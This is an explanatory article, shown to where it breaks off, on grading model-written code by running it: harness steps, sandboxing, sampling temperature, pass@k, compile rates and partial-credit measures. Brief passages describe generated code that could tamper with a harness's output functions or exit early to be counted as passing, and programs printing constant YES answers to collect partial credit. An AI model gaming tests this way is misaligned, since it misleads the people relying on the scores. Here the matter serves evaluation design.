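# Grading generated code by running it: compile, partial-pass and full-pass tiers and the pass@k score

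## How generated code is graded by running it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs from a description in English. Researchers mostly evaluate this ability by running the programs. They compile each program (translate it into a form the machine can execute), run it against a set of tests, and sort the results into tiers: programs that compile, programs that pass at least some of the tests, and programs that pass all of them. Because a model can write a different program each time it receives the same request, researchers also usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test, averaged over a set of problems. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), calls pass@k the de facto standard for code benchmarks, the fixed problem sets on which researchers compare models.

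### From one function to a whole repository

An attempt, or sample, is what a model submits for one problem, and its size varies widely. The smallest common unit is a function. The model receives the function's name, its inputs and a short description, and writes the body. For contest problems, the model writes a complete program that reads input and prints an answer. In other benchmarks, it writes one missing file in an existing project, or a patch, which is a set of edits to fix a reported bug. The largest unit is a repository, the full folder of source code, configuration and build files that makes up a software project.

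In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take tasks of several sizes from the same 58 open-source projects. The average function is 29 lines long, the average file 898 and the average repository 2,464. Code for larger tasks often comes from a coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. The agent's whole run then counts as one attempt. Yang and colleagues freeze the output when the agent stops and grade only that.

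### Why comparing the text fails

The older way to grade a program was to compare its text with a reference solution, a program known to be correct. The strictest version requires an exact match. A looser one, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts how many short runs of words or code symbols the two texts share. These scores are quick to compute and don't require tests. However, a program can resemble the reference and still behave differently, or behave the same despite having very different text.

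Two pieces of code can behave the same even when their text differs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model's answer that differs from the reference only in the name of a loop variable. It scores 58 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares grammatical structure and the flow of data. Another answer in that paper scores 77, although one wrong number breaks the code.

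Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give an extreme example using a function that checks for palindromes. Changing one "not equal" sign to "equal" leaves the text 99% similar to the original but the behaviour 0% similar. A version rewritten in a shorter style behaves identically, though its text is only 48% similar.

Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) report in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* that when their model translated functions from C++ to Java, only 3.1% of the results matched the reference text exactly, while 60.9% returned the right outputs. They also write that BLEU correlates poorly with test results, although BLEU and the tests rank the six translation directions in their table in the same order. BLEU can therefore track averages across tasks of different difficulty, but grading requires it to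 separate a right program from a wrong one on the same problem.

The evidence is much worse for BLEU when it is used to grade code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, they computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs against the reference solution, and for four randomly chosen problems they plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlap so heavily that any cut-off score would let in many wrong programs or throw out many right ones. Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, found the same with a model that turns compiled programs back into higher-level code. On programs compiled without optimisation, right and wrong results had the same mean score, 0.77, on the common four-word form of BLEU. Across all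 their settings, the text measure that correlated best with correctness was CodeBLEU, at 0.35.

Even the averages can mislead. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and sorted them into three difficulty levels. For each generated program, they took the best BLEU score against any human solution.

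| Model | Measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | BLEU | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Passes all tests | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | BLEU | 26.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Passes all tests | 1.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

As the problems get harder, the share of solved problems falls to zero while BLEU rises. GPT-2 also gets a higher BLEU score than the much larger GPT-Neo on the two harder levels, although it solves fewer interview problems and no more competition problems. These shifts in BLEU are in the wrong direction, though they are only two or three points.

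Researchers still use text scores. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations. Unlike text scores, running the code measures its behaviour, but a test suite tries only a finite number of inputs, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

### The harness, step by step

The harness is the software that grades the code. It uses a test suite, the set of tests for one problem, usually made up of unit tests. Each unit test calls the code once and checks the result against a known right answer. For example, one problem in Chen and colleagues' benchmark asks for the sum of all odd elements in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. A unit test for this problem calls the function on the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and checks that it returns 12. Public tests are available to the model, often as worked examples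 in the problem statement. The grader keeps hidden tests from the model so that a program cannot pass by storing the expected answers.

Grading begins with extracting the code from the model's reply. Codex tended to keep writing functions after the requested one, so Chen and colleagues cut the text off when a new line began with a word such as "class", "def" or "print". A reply may also contain no usable program, because the model refused, stopped halfway or used the wrong language. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of contest problems, counts such replies as build errors or runtime errors, following contest practice.

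Next, for a stand-alone function, the harness joins the original prompt, the generated code and the function that runs the tests. For a function or file from a real project, it replaces the original version with the generated code in a copy of the project. Small mismatches can make a correct answer fail. For example, MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, does not tell the model what to name its function, and *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) notes that a strict harness therefore fails answers that use a different name from the one it expects.

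In a compiled language such as C++ or Java, the next step is to compile the code, which either produces something runnable or stops with an error. Python has no separate compile step, so a harness checks whether the code parses and loads. Hendrycks and colleagues try to load each program as a Python module and count a failure as a syntax error, which they say is nearly always the cause.

If the build succeeds, the harness runs the tests under a time limit, and often a memory limit too. Without a time limit one endless loop would stall the whole evaluation. The limit also makes speed part of the grade: on the APPS problems, Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds, and some of Codex's programs gave no wrong answer but ran out of time. The outcome is one of a short list of verdicts:

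- build error: the code does not compile or load;
- runtime error: the program starts and then crashes;
- timeout: the program exceeds its time limit (contest judges keep a separate verdict for memory);
- wrong output: the program finishes and its answer differs from the expected one;
- pass: the program gives the right output on every test within the limits.

Harnesses differ in how much detail they record about the outcome. The contest-style judge in *Idea First, Code Later* reports the first failure. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the harness for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, records only "passed", "timed out" or "failed", so a syntax error and a wrong answer are both recorded as "failed".

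A harness can also misgrade programs. OpenAI warns that correct programs may fail when the grading machine runs short of memory. When *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* replaced an earlier study's scorer with a stricter harness and rescored the same programs, pass@k rose by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The earlier scorer could not parse the tests for eleven problems and gave every answer to them a zero. A gap of a point or two between models graded with different harnesses may therefore be due entirely to the harnesses.

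The standard precaution is to grade the reference solution first. Yang and colleagues ran the original code for all 2,590 of their tasks through the same insertion, build and test steps as the models' code, and kept a task only if the original passed. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), if a test suite will not load or report properly, the harness marks the suite as unusable and does not count the program as passing or failing.

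Generated code has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment it cannot reach out of, because nobody has read the code beforehand and it could delete files or open network connections. Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs inside gVisor, which puts an emulated layer between a program and the host machine, and blocked all network traffic that the experiment did not need. OpenAI ships its public harness with the line that executes the code switched off, so that users have to find the warning before they turn it on. An adaptation by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, runs each program in its own process and temporary folder and disables the commands for deleting files and killing other processes, but its comments include a warning that this "is NOT a security sandbox".

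Isolation protects the grade as well as the machine. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* uses a fresh container for every attempt, so nothing one program leaves behind can affect the next. A program might also end its own process before the tests have run, and a harness could mistake an exit without an error for a pass. The stricter harness in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* requires an explicit success signal after the last test. Before any generated code starts, it also stores its own copy of the function that writes the result, in case that code tampers with the output functions. This catches accidents, but the paper states that it would not stop code written to defeat it.

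### Sampling and temperature

Repeated attempts at the same problem differ because a language model's text is generated partly at random. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a quite different program.

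A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software draws it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.8 these become about 65%, 28% and 7%. At T = 0.2 the first token's probability rises to 97% and the third's falls to almost zero. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so every attempt comes out nearly the same.

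The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts count. A low temperature works better for a single attempt because it keeps the sample close to the model's most likely output. With many attempts, a higher temperature helps because the samples vary more and only one has to work. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A pass@k score therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings. Graders often can't control those settings when they test agents. Yang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 when they called models directly, but left the coding agents Codex (a later OpenAI product that reuses the name) and Claude Code at their default settings.

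Problems also differ widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three examples from their benchmark, which the largest Codex model has a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing in a single attempt. The problem with the 0.17 chance is the sum of odd elements described above.

### From SPoC to HumanEval

Counting success over several tries predates the name pass@k, though the early version used a different rule. SPoC, a 2019 Stanford project by Kulal and colleagues, aimed to translate pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain words, into working C++. Their model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined these into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. Each trial allowed one compilation and one run on the public tests. The search stopped when a program passed all the public tests or after B trials. The system then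 had to submit one final program, which the graders checked on both the public and the hidden tests. The paper's printed example has five public tests and eight hidden ones. Kulal and colleagues called their measure "success rate at B". With 100 trials it reached 44.7%, compared with about 25% for taking the top translation of every line.

Two years later, Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems were already public. They generated 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 for one full evaluation, and used them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of k programs passes the tests.

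Chen and colleagues credit this measure to Kulal and colleagues, writing that the SPoC paper evaluates correctness "using the pass@k metric". The term does not appear in that paper, and the two rules can give different results. Suppose the twelfth program in a search passes every public test but fails a hidden one, while the fortieth would have passed them all. Under SPoC's rule, the system submits the twelfth and fails. Under pass@k, the problem counts as solved if the fortieth program is among the k samples. Unlike pass@k, SPoC's score therefore also depends on how well the system chooses a program without seeing the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in their paper, describing pass@k as the best of k samples chosen by an "oracle" that knows the tests in advance.

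A closer precedent is the 2020 translation study by Lachaux and colleagues. Their model kept its N most probable translations of each function, and one of their measures counted the function as solved if any of the N passed. They also reported how often the single most probable translation passed. From Java to Python with ten candidates, the figures were 64.4% and 49.0%. The gap of about 15 points shows how much is lost by having to choose one translation, at least when the choice is based on the model's own probabilities.

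HumanEval no longer separates strong models, though its scoring method is still used. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, and reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of patches for real bug reports.

### One problem, ten attempts

In an invented example that illustrates the tiers, a model makes ten attempts at one problem, which has a suite of ten tests. Later sections reuse this example.

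| Attempt | Compiles | Tests passed, of 10 | Highest tier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | none |
| 2 | no | – | none |
| 3 | yes | 0 | compile |
| 4 | yes | 0 | compile |
| 5 | yes | 3 | partial pass |
| 6 | yes | 5 | partial pass |
| 7 | yes | 8 | partial pass |
| 8 | yes | 9 | partial pass |
| 9 | yes | 10 | full pass |
| 10 | yes | 10 | full pass |

The tiers are nested, so an attempt that reaches a higher tier also counts in the lower ones. Eight attempts compile. Six of those pass at least one test and reach the partial-pass tier. Of those six, two pass every test and reach the full-pass tier, and four pass only some.

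Sorting the attempts into these tiers requires a harness that runs every test and records every result. OpenAI's HumanEval harness would record two of these attempts as passed and the other eight as failed or timed out. A contest judge that reports only the first failure would identify the two build errors, but it could give the same verdict to attempt 8, which fails one test, and attempt 3, which passes none.

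## What compiling shows

Eight of the ten attempts in the example reach the compile tier, meaning they build without an error or, in an interpreted language such as Python, load without one. The strength of this result depends mostly on the programming language, because some compilers check far more than others.

### What a compiler checks

A build can fail for several reasons:

- syntax: the text has to follow the grammar of the language, so a missing bracket is enough to break it;
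- names: every variable, function and type that the code mentions has to exist and be visible at that point;
- types: values have to fit where the code uses them, so a program can't pass a piece of text to a function that expects a number;
- dependencies: the compiler has to find the libraries and files that the code imports, in suitable versions;
- linking: in languages such as C and C++, a tool called a linker joins the compiled pieces into one program, and it stops if a piece calls a function that doesn't exist in any of them.

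Compilers for C++, Java and Rust check names and types throughout the program before any of it runs. Rust's compiler also enforces rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory at a given moment.

Python checks much less than Java before running code. Loading a module (a Python file) parses it and then runs its top-level statements, which usually import libraries and define functions. The bodies of those functions don't run until something calls them, so a misspelt name inside one, which Java would reject at build time, causes no error until a test reaches that line.

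In the *PROBE* benchmark (2026), a large share of the failures in C, C++ and especially Rust were programs that did not compile. The mix of failures was very different in interpreted languages.

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and the harness can either check the types or run the program without checking them. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a set of benchmarks in many programming languages, skipped the check for TypeScript programs written by Codex. Codex's pass@1 score did not change significantly, which suggests that the type checker had mostly rejected programs that would have failed their tests anyway.

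### Compile rate and compile@k

The compile rate is the share of attempts that compile, averaged over problems. Compile@k is pass@k with compiling counted as success, and researchers estimate it the same way. Compile@1 equals the compile rate. In the example, only attempts 1 and 2 of the ten fail to compile, so the compile rate is 80%. Those two form one of the 45 possible pairs, so compile@2 is 44/45, or about 98%. Compile@3 is 100% because any three attempts include at least one that compiles.

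Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored syntax, compiling and full passes separately in *CoderUJB*. In one part of their benchmark, each model made 20 attempts at writing each of 238 functions from 17 open-source Java projects, with an average of about 162 tests per function. The table shows the k = 1 scores for versions of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. The "Instruct" versions had extra training in following instructions.

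| Model | Correct syntax | Compiles | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 92.63% | 69.58% | 15.06% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 94.14% | 63.49% | 21.91% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 96.16% | 61.58% | 22.82% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct-7B | 90.53% | 40.65% | 13.38% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct-13B | 95.99% | 40.76% | 13.28% |

Depending on the model, between 23% and 55% of attempts had correct syntax but did not compile. A load check in Python would miss many comparable mistakes, so a Python compile rate is closer to the first column of this table than to the second.

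*SolContractEval* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used compile@k for Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In each of 124 tasks, a model filled in the function bodies of a real contract. The harness put the result back into the original source file and compiled it. It then replayed the contract's first 1,000 transactions and checked whether the new version behaved like the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a compile@1 of 85.48% and a pass@1 of 40.65%.

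Differences in compile rates shrink with more attempts. GPT-4o was 17 points behind Claude on compile@1, at 68.54%, but less than three points behind on compile@5, at 94.35% against 96.77%. Their pass@5 scores were much lower, at 45.16% and 49.19%.

Ye and colleagues write that they used a single completion per task at temperature zero for the k = 1 scores, but 40.65% does not correspond to a whole number of the 124 tasks. It matches 252 out of 620, so the scores are probably averages over the five random samples per task they drew for larger k.

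SolContractEval doesn't score syntax separately, but Ye and colleagues sorted the compilers' error messages. About 37% concerned syntax, 36% types and 22% declarations, such as the use of a name the contract never defined.

### Hard cases

A program can compile without doing anything useful. A stub, which is a function with the right name and inputs but no real content, still reaches the compile tier. Its body can be just "pass" in Python or "return null" in Java. Attempts 3 and 4 in the example compile but pass no tests, so they could be stubs or serious solutions with one fatal bug.

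A Python file that calls "summ" instead of "sum" inside a function reaches the compile tier but then crashes in testing. A model can therefore have a higher compile rate in Python than in C++ even if it makes the same number of mistakes in both.

A correct function can also miss the compile tier. For example, a Java function that uses lists properly won't compile if the file doesn't import Java's list type. If the task asks only for the function and the harness doesn't add the import, a correct answer counts as a build error. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues gave the models the outside definitions that each contract depended on.

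Compiler versions cause similar trouble. Solidity 0.4.21 added the keyword "emit" for triggering an event, a kind of log entry, and older contracts don't use it. Errors in triggering events made up 22% of compile errors in SolContractEval. Some of the contracts with these errors may have had sound logic and failed only because they used the syntax of a different version.

### Compile errors in 2019 and 2021

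In SPoC's search for working C++ programs, compile errors made up 88.7% of the failures. Translating line by line probably contributed, since one line could easily declare a variable that another had already declared.

By 2021, some models rarely made syntax errors in Python. On the introductory problems in APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues found syntax errors in about 59% of GPT-3's programs and about 3% of GPT-Neo's. GPT-3 was more than sixty times larger, but the researchers gave it only two worked examples, whereas they fine-tuned GPT-Neo on APPS. They suggested that separate models for repairing code that doesn't compile might become unnecessary. However, GPT-Neo solved very few of these problems, so nearly all of its failures were programs that compiled but failed their tests.

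### Where compiling is still hard

Stand-alone programs that strong models write in common languages now rarely fail to compile. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that only 4.62% of GPT-5's Java programs failed to compile, compared with 13.73% in OCaml and 24.28% in Haskell, functional languages with much less public code to train on. Small models' code fails far more often. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), 67.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 50.9% of Qwen2.5 7B's did not compile.

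Code that has to fit into an existing project is harder to get to compile, even when it is only one function long. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote functions directly from a prompt, and only 54.7% to 71.9% of those functions built successfully.

The lowest compile rates come from tasks that use codebases not in a model's training data. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, set tasks that required using three C++ libraries. These libraries first appeared in March 2025, after the models' training data ended, as far as the researchers could establish. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025, wrote code that compiled for between 0% and 20% of the tasks. Retrieval, which adds relevant snippets of the library's code to the prompt,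 raised this to between 4% and 44%.

On the Hexi library, 44.2% of the attempts by Claude with retrieval compiled and 39.4% passed all the tests. Most of the code that compiled there was also correct, so compiling was the main obstacle. On the reaction library, 11.6% of its attempts compiled and only 2.2% passed all the tests.

The models mainly lacked knowledge of the libraries. Ou and colleagues trained a model with just 14 billion parameters on Hexi's code and on exercises generated from it, and its compile rate on Hexi was 54.2%. Newer general models may do better than those of 2025, but any model will be used with libraries newer than its training data.

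Compile rates also differ among systems that build whole applications. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Large Multi-modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems*, compared five coding systems on 101 Android apps. All five used the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the differences came from the software around it and how each system handled the requirements. MetaGPT assigns roles such as product manager and programmer to different agents, and its apps compiled 23.3% of the time. All the apps built by the researchers' own system, ARC, compiled. ARC writes tests for each part of an app and revises the code until it passes them.

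### Using compile errors

A compile error helps with repair because it comes with a message and a line number. In SPoC, though, the line number was wrong 21.7% of the time. For example, the compiler reports an undeclared variable at the line that uses it, which may be far from the line that should have declared it.

Kulal and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the faulty line from the error message, the code and the pseudocode. The search then used the current translation of that line less often. This reduced the number of trials for 15.5% of the programs, by a median of 26. They also tried compiling only the beginning of a failed program, up to a suspect line. If that part did not compile, the search could skip every other program that began with the same lines.

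In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi gave 16 open models access to gcc, a widely used C compiler, and set them 699 tasks. When a program failed to compile, the model received its code and the error message and tried again, for up to five iterations. Every model's compile rate rose, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, which had the highest initial rate, went from 92.0% to 99.9%.

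The feedback worked best when the message pointed to a specific repair. On the tasks that improved most, calls to undefined functions and missing main functions (where a C program starts) fell by 87%, and syntax errors fell by 75%. Replies in the wrong programming language fell by only 44%.

A system can also apply the compiler's rules during generation by blocking continuations that would break them. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), enforcing TypeScript's type rules this way cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval problems and 52.1% on MBPP problems. Enforcing syntax alone helped much less. Enforcing the type rules also improved pass@1, so some programs had failed only because of a type error.

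### Compiling more without solving more

Often, though, removing the compile error isn't enough to make a program correct. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three of their tasks by hand, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, the number that failed to build, crashed or did not attempt the task fell from 26 to 14. Most of the gain was in partly correct programs, which rose from 10 to 18, while fully correct ones rose from 12 to 16. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because an error message helps a model get its code to compile but doesn't describe what the program is supposed to do.

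The compile rate and the full-pass rate can rank two models in opposite orders. In the CoderUJB table, code from the largest base model compiles eight points less often than code from the smallest, but passes all the tests nearly eight points more often. About 37% of the largest model's programs that compile are fully correct, compared with 22% of the smallest model's. In SolContractEval, code from Qwen2.5-Coder compiles more often than code from Gemini 2.0 Flash (68.54% against 63.55%) but has a lower pass@1 (25.97% against 29.03%).

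A kind of program that compiles more often can also be correct less often. For four of the six models in SolContractEval, contracts for ERC721, a standard for unique digital tokens, compiled at rates well above the model's overall average. But the models got these contracts right less often than any other major type. Ye and colleagues explain that ERC721 contracts mostly use recent compiler versions, which avoids version errors, but that their rules about ownership and permission are harder to implement.

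In the Android tests, apps by the coding assistant Copilot compiled 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for apps by Cursor, another assistant. The shares that passed their whole test suite were much closer, at 12.3% and 10.3%. Kong and colleagues also gave ARC a more detailed and a less detailed version of each app's requirements. Every app compiled with both versions, but 31.7% passed the whole suite with the more detailed requirements, compared with 18.3% with the less detailed ones.

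## What passing some of the tests shows

Attempts 5 to 8 in the running example pass some but not all of their tests. Researchers give programs like these partial credit in several ways. The measures often have similar names, but they can rank the same models in different orders.

### Five measures of partial success

The partial-pass tier includes full passes, while a narrower count leaves them out. The other measures start from the test pass fraction, which is the number of tests an attempt passes divided by the number in the suite. If n attempts at a problem have fractions f₁ to fₙ, their mean is

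(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n.

An attempt that fails to compile usually gets a fraction of zero. One variant of the mean leaves those attempts out, and another squares each fraction before averaging. In the example, the ten fractions add up to 4.5 and their squares to 3.79.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test passed (partial-pass tier) | 6 of 10 attempts | 60% |
| Some tests passed, but not all (partial only) | 4 of 10 attempts | 40% |
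| Mean fraction, failed builds counted as zero | 4.5 / 10 | 0.45 |
| Mean fraction, compiled attempts only | 4.5 / 8 | 0.56 |
| Mean squared fraction, failed builds counted as zero | 3.79 / 10 | 0.38 |

For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues generated one program per problem and averaged the fraction of tests each program passed, counting failed builds as zero. They call this the "test case average". Their "strict accuracy" is the share of problems whose program passes every test, which equals pass@1 for a single attempt. Two 2026 papers on training code models, *SpecCoder* and *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, use the test case average under the name AvgPassRatio.

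The squared version appears as "pass-ratio@n" in *Chain of Grounded Objectives* (Yeo, Hwang and Ma, 2025). Squaring gives more weight to programs that pass most of their tests. It cuts attempt 5's fraction from 0.3 to 0.09, but attempt 8's only from 0.9 to 0.81.

The average score also depends on whether results are averaged within each problem first or pooled across all tests. Suppose one program passes 90 of 100 tests on its problem and another passes none of five on a different problem. The mean of the two fractions is 45%, but pooling the tests gives 90 out of 105, or 86%. Hendrycks and colleagues average within each problem first, so every problem counts equally regardless of how many tests it has.

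Some of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to quality. If the example's suite gained an eleventh test that any program that compiles would pass, the partial-pass tier would grow from six attempts to eight with no change to the programs. The mean over compiled attempts can even rise because of a new error. Attempt 3 compiles but passes no tests, so if it stopped compiling, that mean would rise from 0.56 to 0.64.

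The partial-only count falls when a program goes from passing nine of ten tests to passing all ten, so a lower count can mean the programs have improved. The count is more useful for showing how many programs might be worth repairing. For example, the system in *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) takes the best program that still fails, diagnoses the fault and applies a small patch.

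The next table compares the running example with ten attempts from each of two more invented models. Every attempt by model B compiles and passes four of the ten tests. Six of model C's attempts fail to compile, and the other four pass all ten tests.

| Measure | Running example | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one test passed | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Partial only | 40% | 100% | 0% |
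| Mean fraction, failed builds as zero | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean fraction, compiled only | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared fraction | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Full passes | 20% | 0% | 40% |

Model B never solves the problem but does best on the partial-pass tier. Model C solves it twice as often as the model in the running example, yet has a lower mean fraction. Squaring the fractions puts model C narrowly ahead. Averaging only over compiled attempts gives it a perfect score, even though most of its programs don't compile.

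### The case for partial credit

The argument for partial credit is that full passes may be too rare to show that a model is improving. The argument also depends on two assumptions about the tests. The first is that they check distinct requirements, so that each test passed is a separate achievement. The second is that a program that passes more tests is closer to being correct. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* describes AvgPassRatio as capturing "the degree of code correctness". That description depends on both assumptions, because a measure can be very sensitive and still respond to something other than correctness.

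### When full passes are rare

The early results on APPS support the point that the average share of tests passed is more sensitive than strict accuracy, the share of problems solved. On the introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on average but solved only 3.9% of the problems. The two GPT-2 models solved 1.0% and 1.3% of the 1,000 problems, a difference of three problems, while their test averages were 5.6% and 7.4%. On the competition problems, all four models had a strict accuracy of 0.00%, but their averages ranged from 0.2% to 6.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the average because strict accuracy could hide improvements. They added that researchers might need only strict accuracy once models became good enough.

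OpenAI's researchers dropped the average share of tests passed when they tested Codex on APPS. They thought it served only to make the measurements less noisy while strict accuracy was so low. Drawing more programs also reduces the noise. With up to 1,000 attempts per problem, they reported a pass@1 of 0.02% for Codex on the competition problems. At that rate, one attempt at each of 1,000 problems would usually produce no correct program.

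The average also combines full and partial passes. Full passes account for 3.9 of GPT-Neo's 14.7 points. The other 10.8 points come from programs that failed at least one test. On average, those programs passed about 11% of their tests. The abstract of the APPS paper says that GPT-Neo can pass about 20% of the tests on introductory problems, but that figure is based on the best of five programs for each problem. Even with five tries, GPT-Neo solved only 5.5% of the problems.

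When models solve most problems, partial credit adds little. Zalmanovici, Raz and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Unseen Code Tests In Infinitum*, tested ten models on 135 Python problems whose prompts spelled out the algorithm step by step. GPT-4o solved 93% of the problems and had a partial score of 95%. Among weaker models, the choice of measure affected the comparison:

| Model | Passed every test | Partial score |
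|---|---|---|
| Granite 34B | 54% | 62% |
| Granite 8B | 50% | 62% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 45% | 51% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43% | 52% |

The larger Granite model solves more problems but has no advantage in partial credit, and the order of CodeLlama and Mixtral reverses between the two columns. These gaps are small, since two percentage points on 135 problems is about three programs. Still, a researcher choosing between CodeLlama and Mixtral would pick a different model depending on the column used.

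### Whether tests stand for separate requirements

Zalmanovici and colleagues compare their partial score to a school exam in which every question earns equal marks, so a program that passes six of eight tests gets 0.75. An exam grade makes sense if the questions cover different material and guessing earns little, but test suites often don't meet those conditions.

Some APPS problems, for instance, have only two possible answers, YES and NO. If half the tests expect YES, a program that prints YES for every input gets a fraction of 0.5. Attempt 6 in the example has the same fraction, so a reader can't tell a constant answer from a half-finished solution by the fraction alone. Hendrycks and colleagues found that even the models of 2021 could easily narrow their output to these two words. On problems with only two or three tests, such guesses sometimes produced a full pass.

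One remedy is to subtract the credit that a program would get for nothing. *CoreCodeBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in existing projects, first counts the tests that pass before the model has changed any code. Its PassRate is

(tests passed − tests that already passed) / (all tests − tests that already passed).

If the unchanged code passes four of ten tests and the model's version passes seven, the raw fraction is 0.7 but the PassRate is 3/6, or 0.5. A version that breaks existing behaviour and passes only three gets a negative score. However, PassRate corrects only for tests that the unchanged code passes, so a program that always gives the same answer to a YES/NO problem would still earn credit.

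Tests also repeat one another. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs written by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, passed each test in TACO, a large collection of programming problems. It classed a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs for that problem passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy. A program can therefore pass a high fraction of the tests for many of these problems without passing any that most programs fail.

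In the running example, attempt 7 passes eight of the ten tests. Suppose those eight all check ordinary lists in slightly different ways, and the two it fails check an empty list and a list of negative numbers. The attempt scores 0.8 if we count tests, but 0.33 if we count requirements, because it meets only one of the three.

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) uses linear algebra to describe this repetition. Each row of a table stands for a wrong program and each column for a test, and each cell records the result as 1 or 0. Many rows are identical, and others are combinations of other rows. The rank of the table is the number of rows left after removing every row that the remaining ones can produce. The minimum number of tests needed to tell all the independent kinds of error apart is at most this rank. Adding more tests than that may change the fraction of tests every program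 passes without revealing a new kind of error.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, tried to build test suites with less repetition. They started from CodeContests+, which has about 100 tests per problem, many of them similar. A language model wrote programs that passed some of the tests but not all, then wrote new tests designed to make those programs fail. The researchers grouped the tests by which faulty programs they caught and picked from every group, which produced suites of about 200 tests. The same program could pass quite different fractions of the old and new suites, because the fraction depends on both the program and the choice of tests.

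### When one bug fails many tests

The fraction of tests a program passes can overstate how much of the program works when tests repeat each other, and understate it when tests rely on the same code. If every test depends on one helper function, a bug in that function can reduce the fraction to zero even though the rest of the program is right.

This problem arose in *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), a study in which 58 programmers, mostly students, wrote eleven functions for a shopping-list program in C. About half of the programmers had suggestions from a Codex model. A test of the function that deletes an item has to create a list and add an item first, so if the function for adding items is broken, the test fails even when the deletion code is correct. Also, 19 of the 58 submissions did not compile as a whole, so ordinary testing would have given them no credit.

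The researchers therefore tested each function separately:

1. They extracted one of the participant's functions, along with any helper functions and data structures it needed.
2. They replaced the program's other main functions with their own versions, which they knew to be correct.
3. They compiled the combined program and ran the tests for the extracted function. If it did not compile, they counted its tests as failed.

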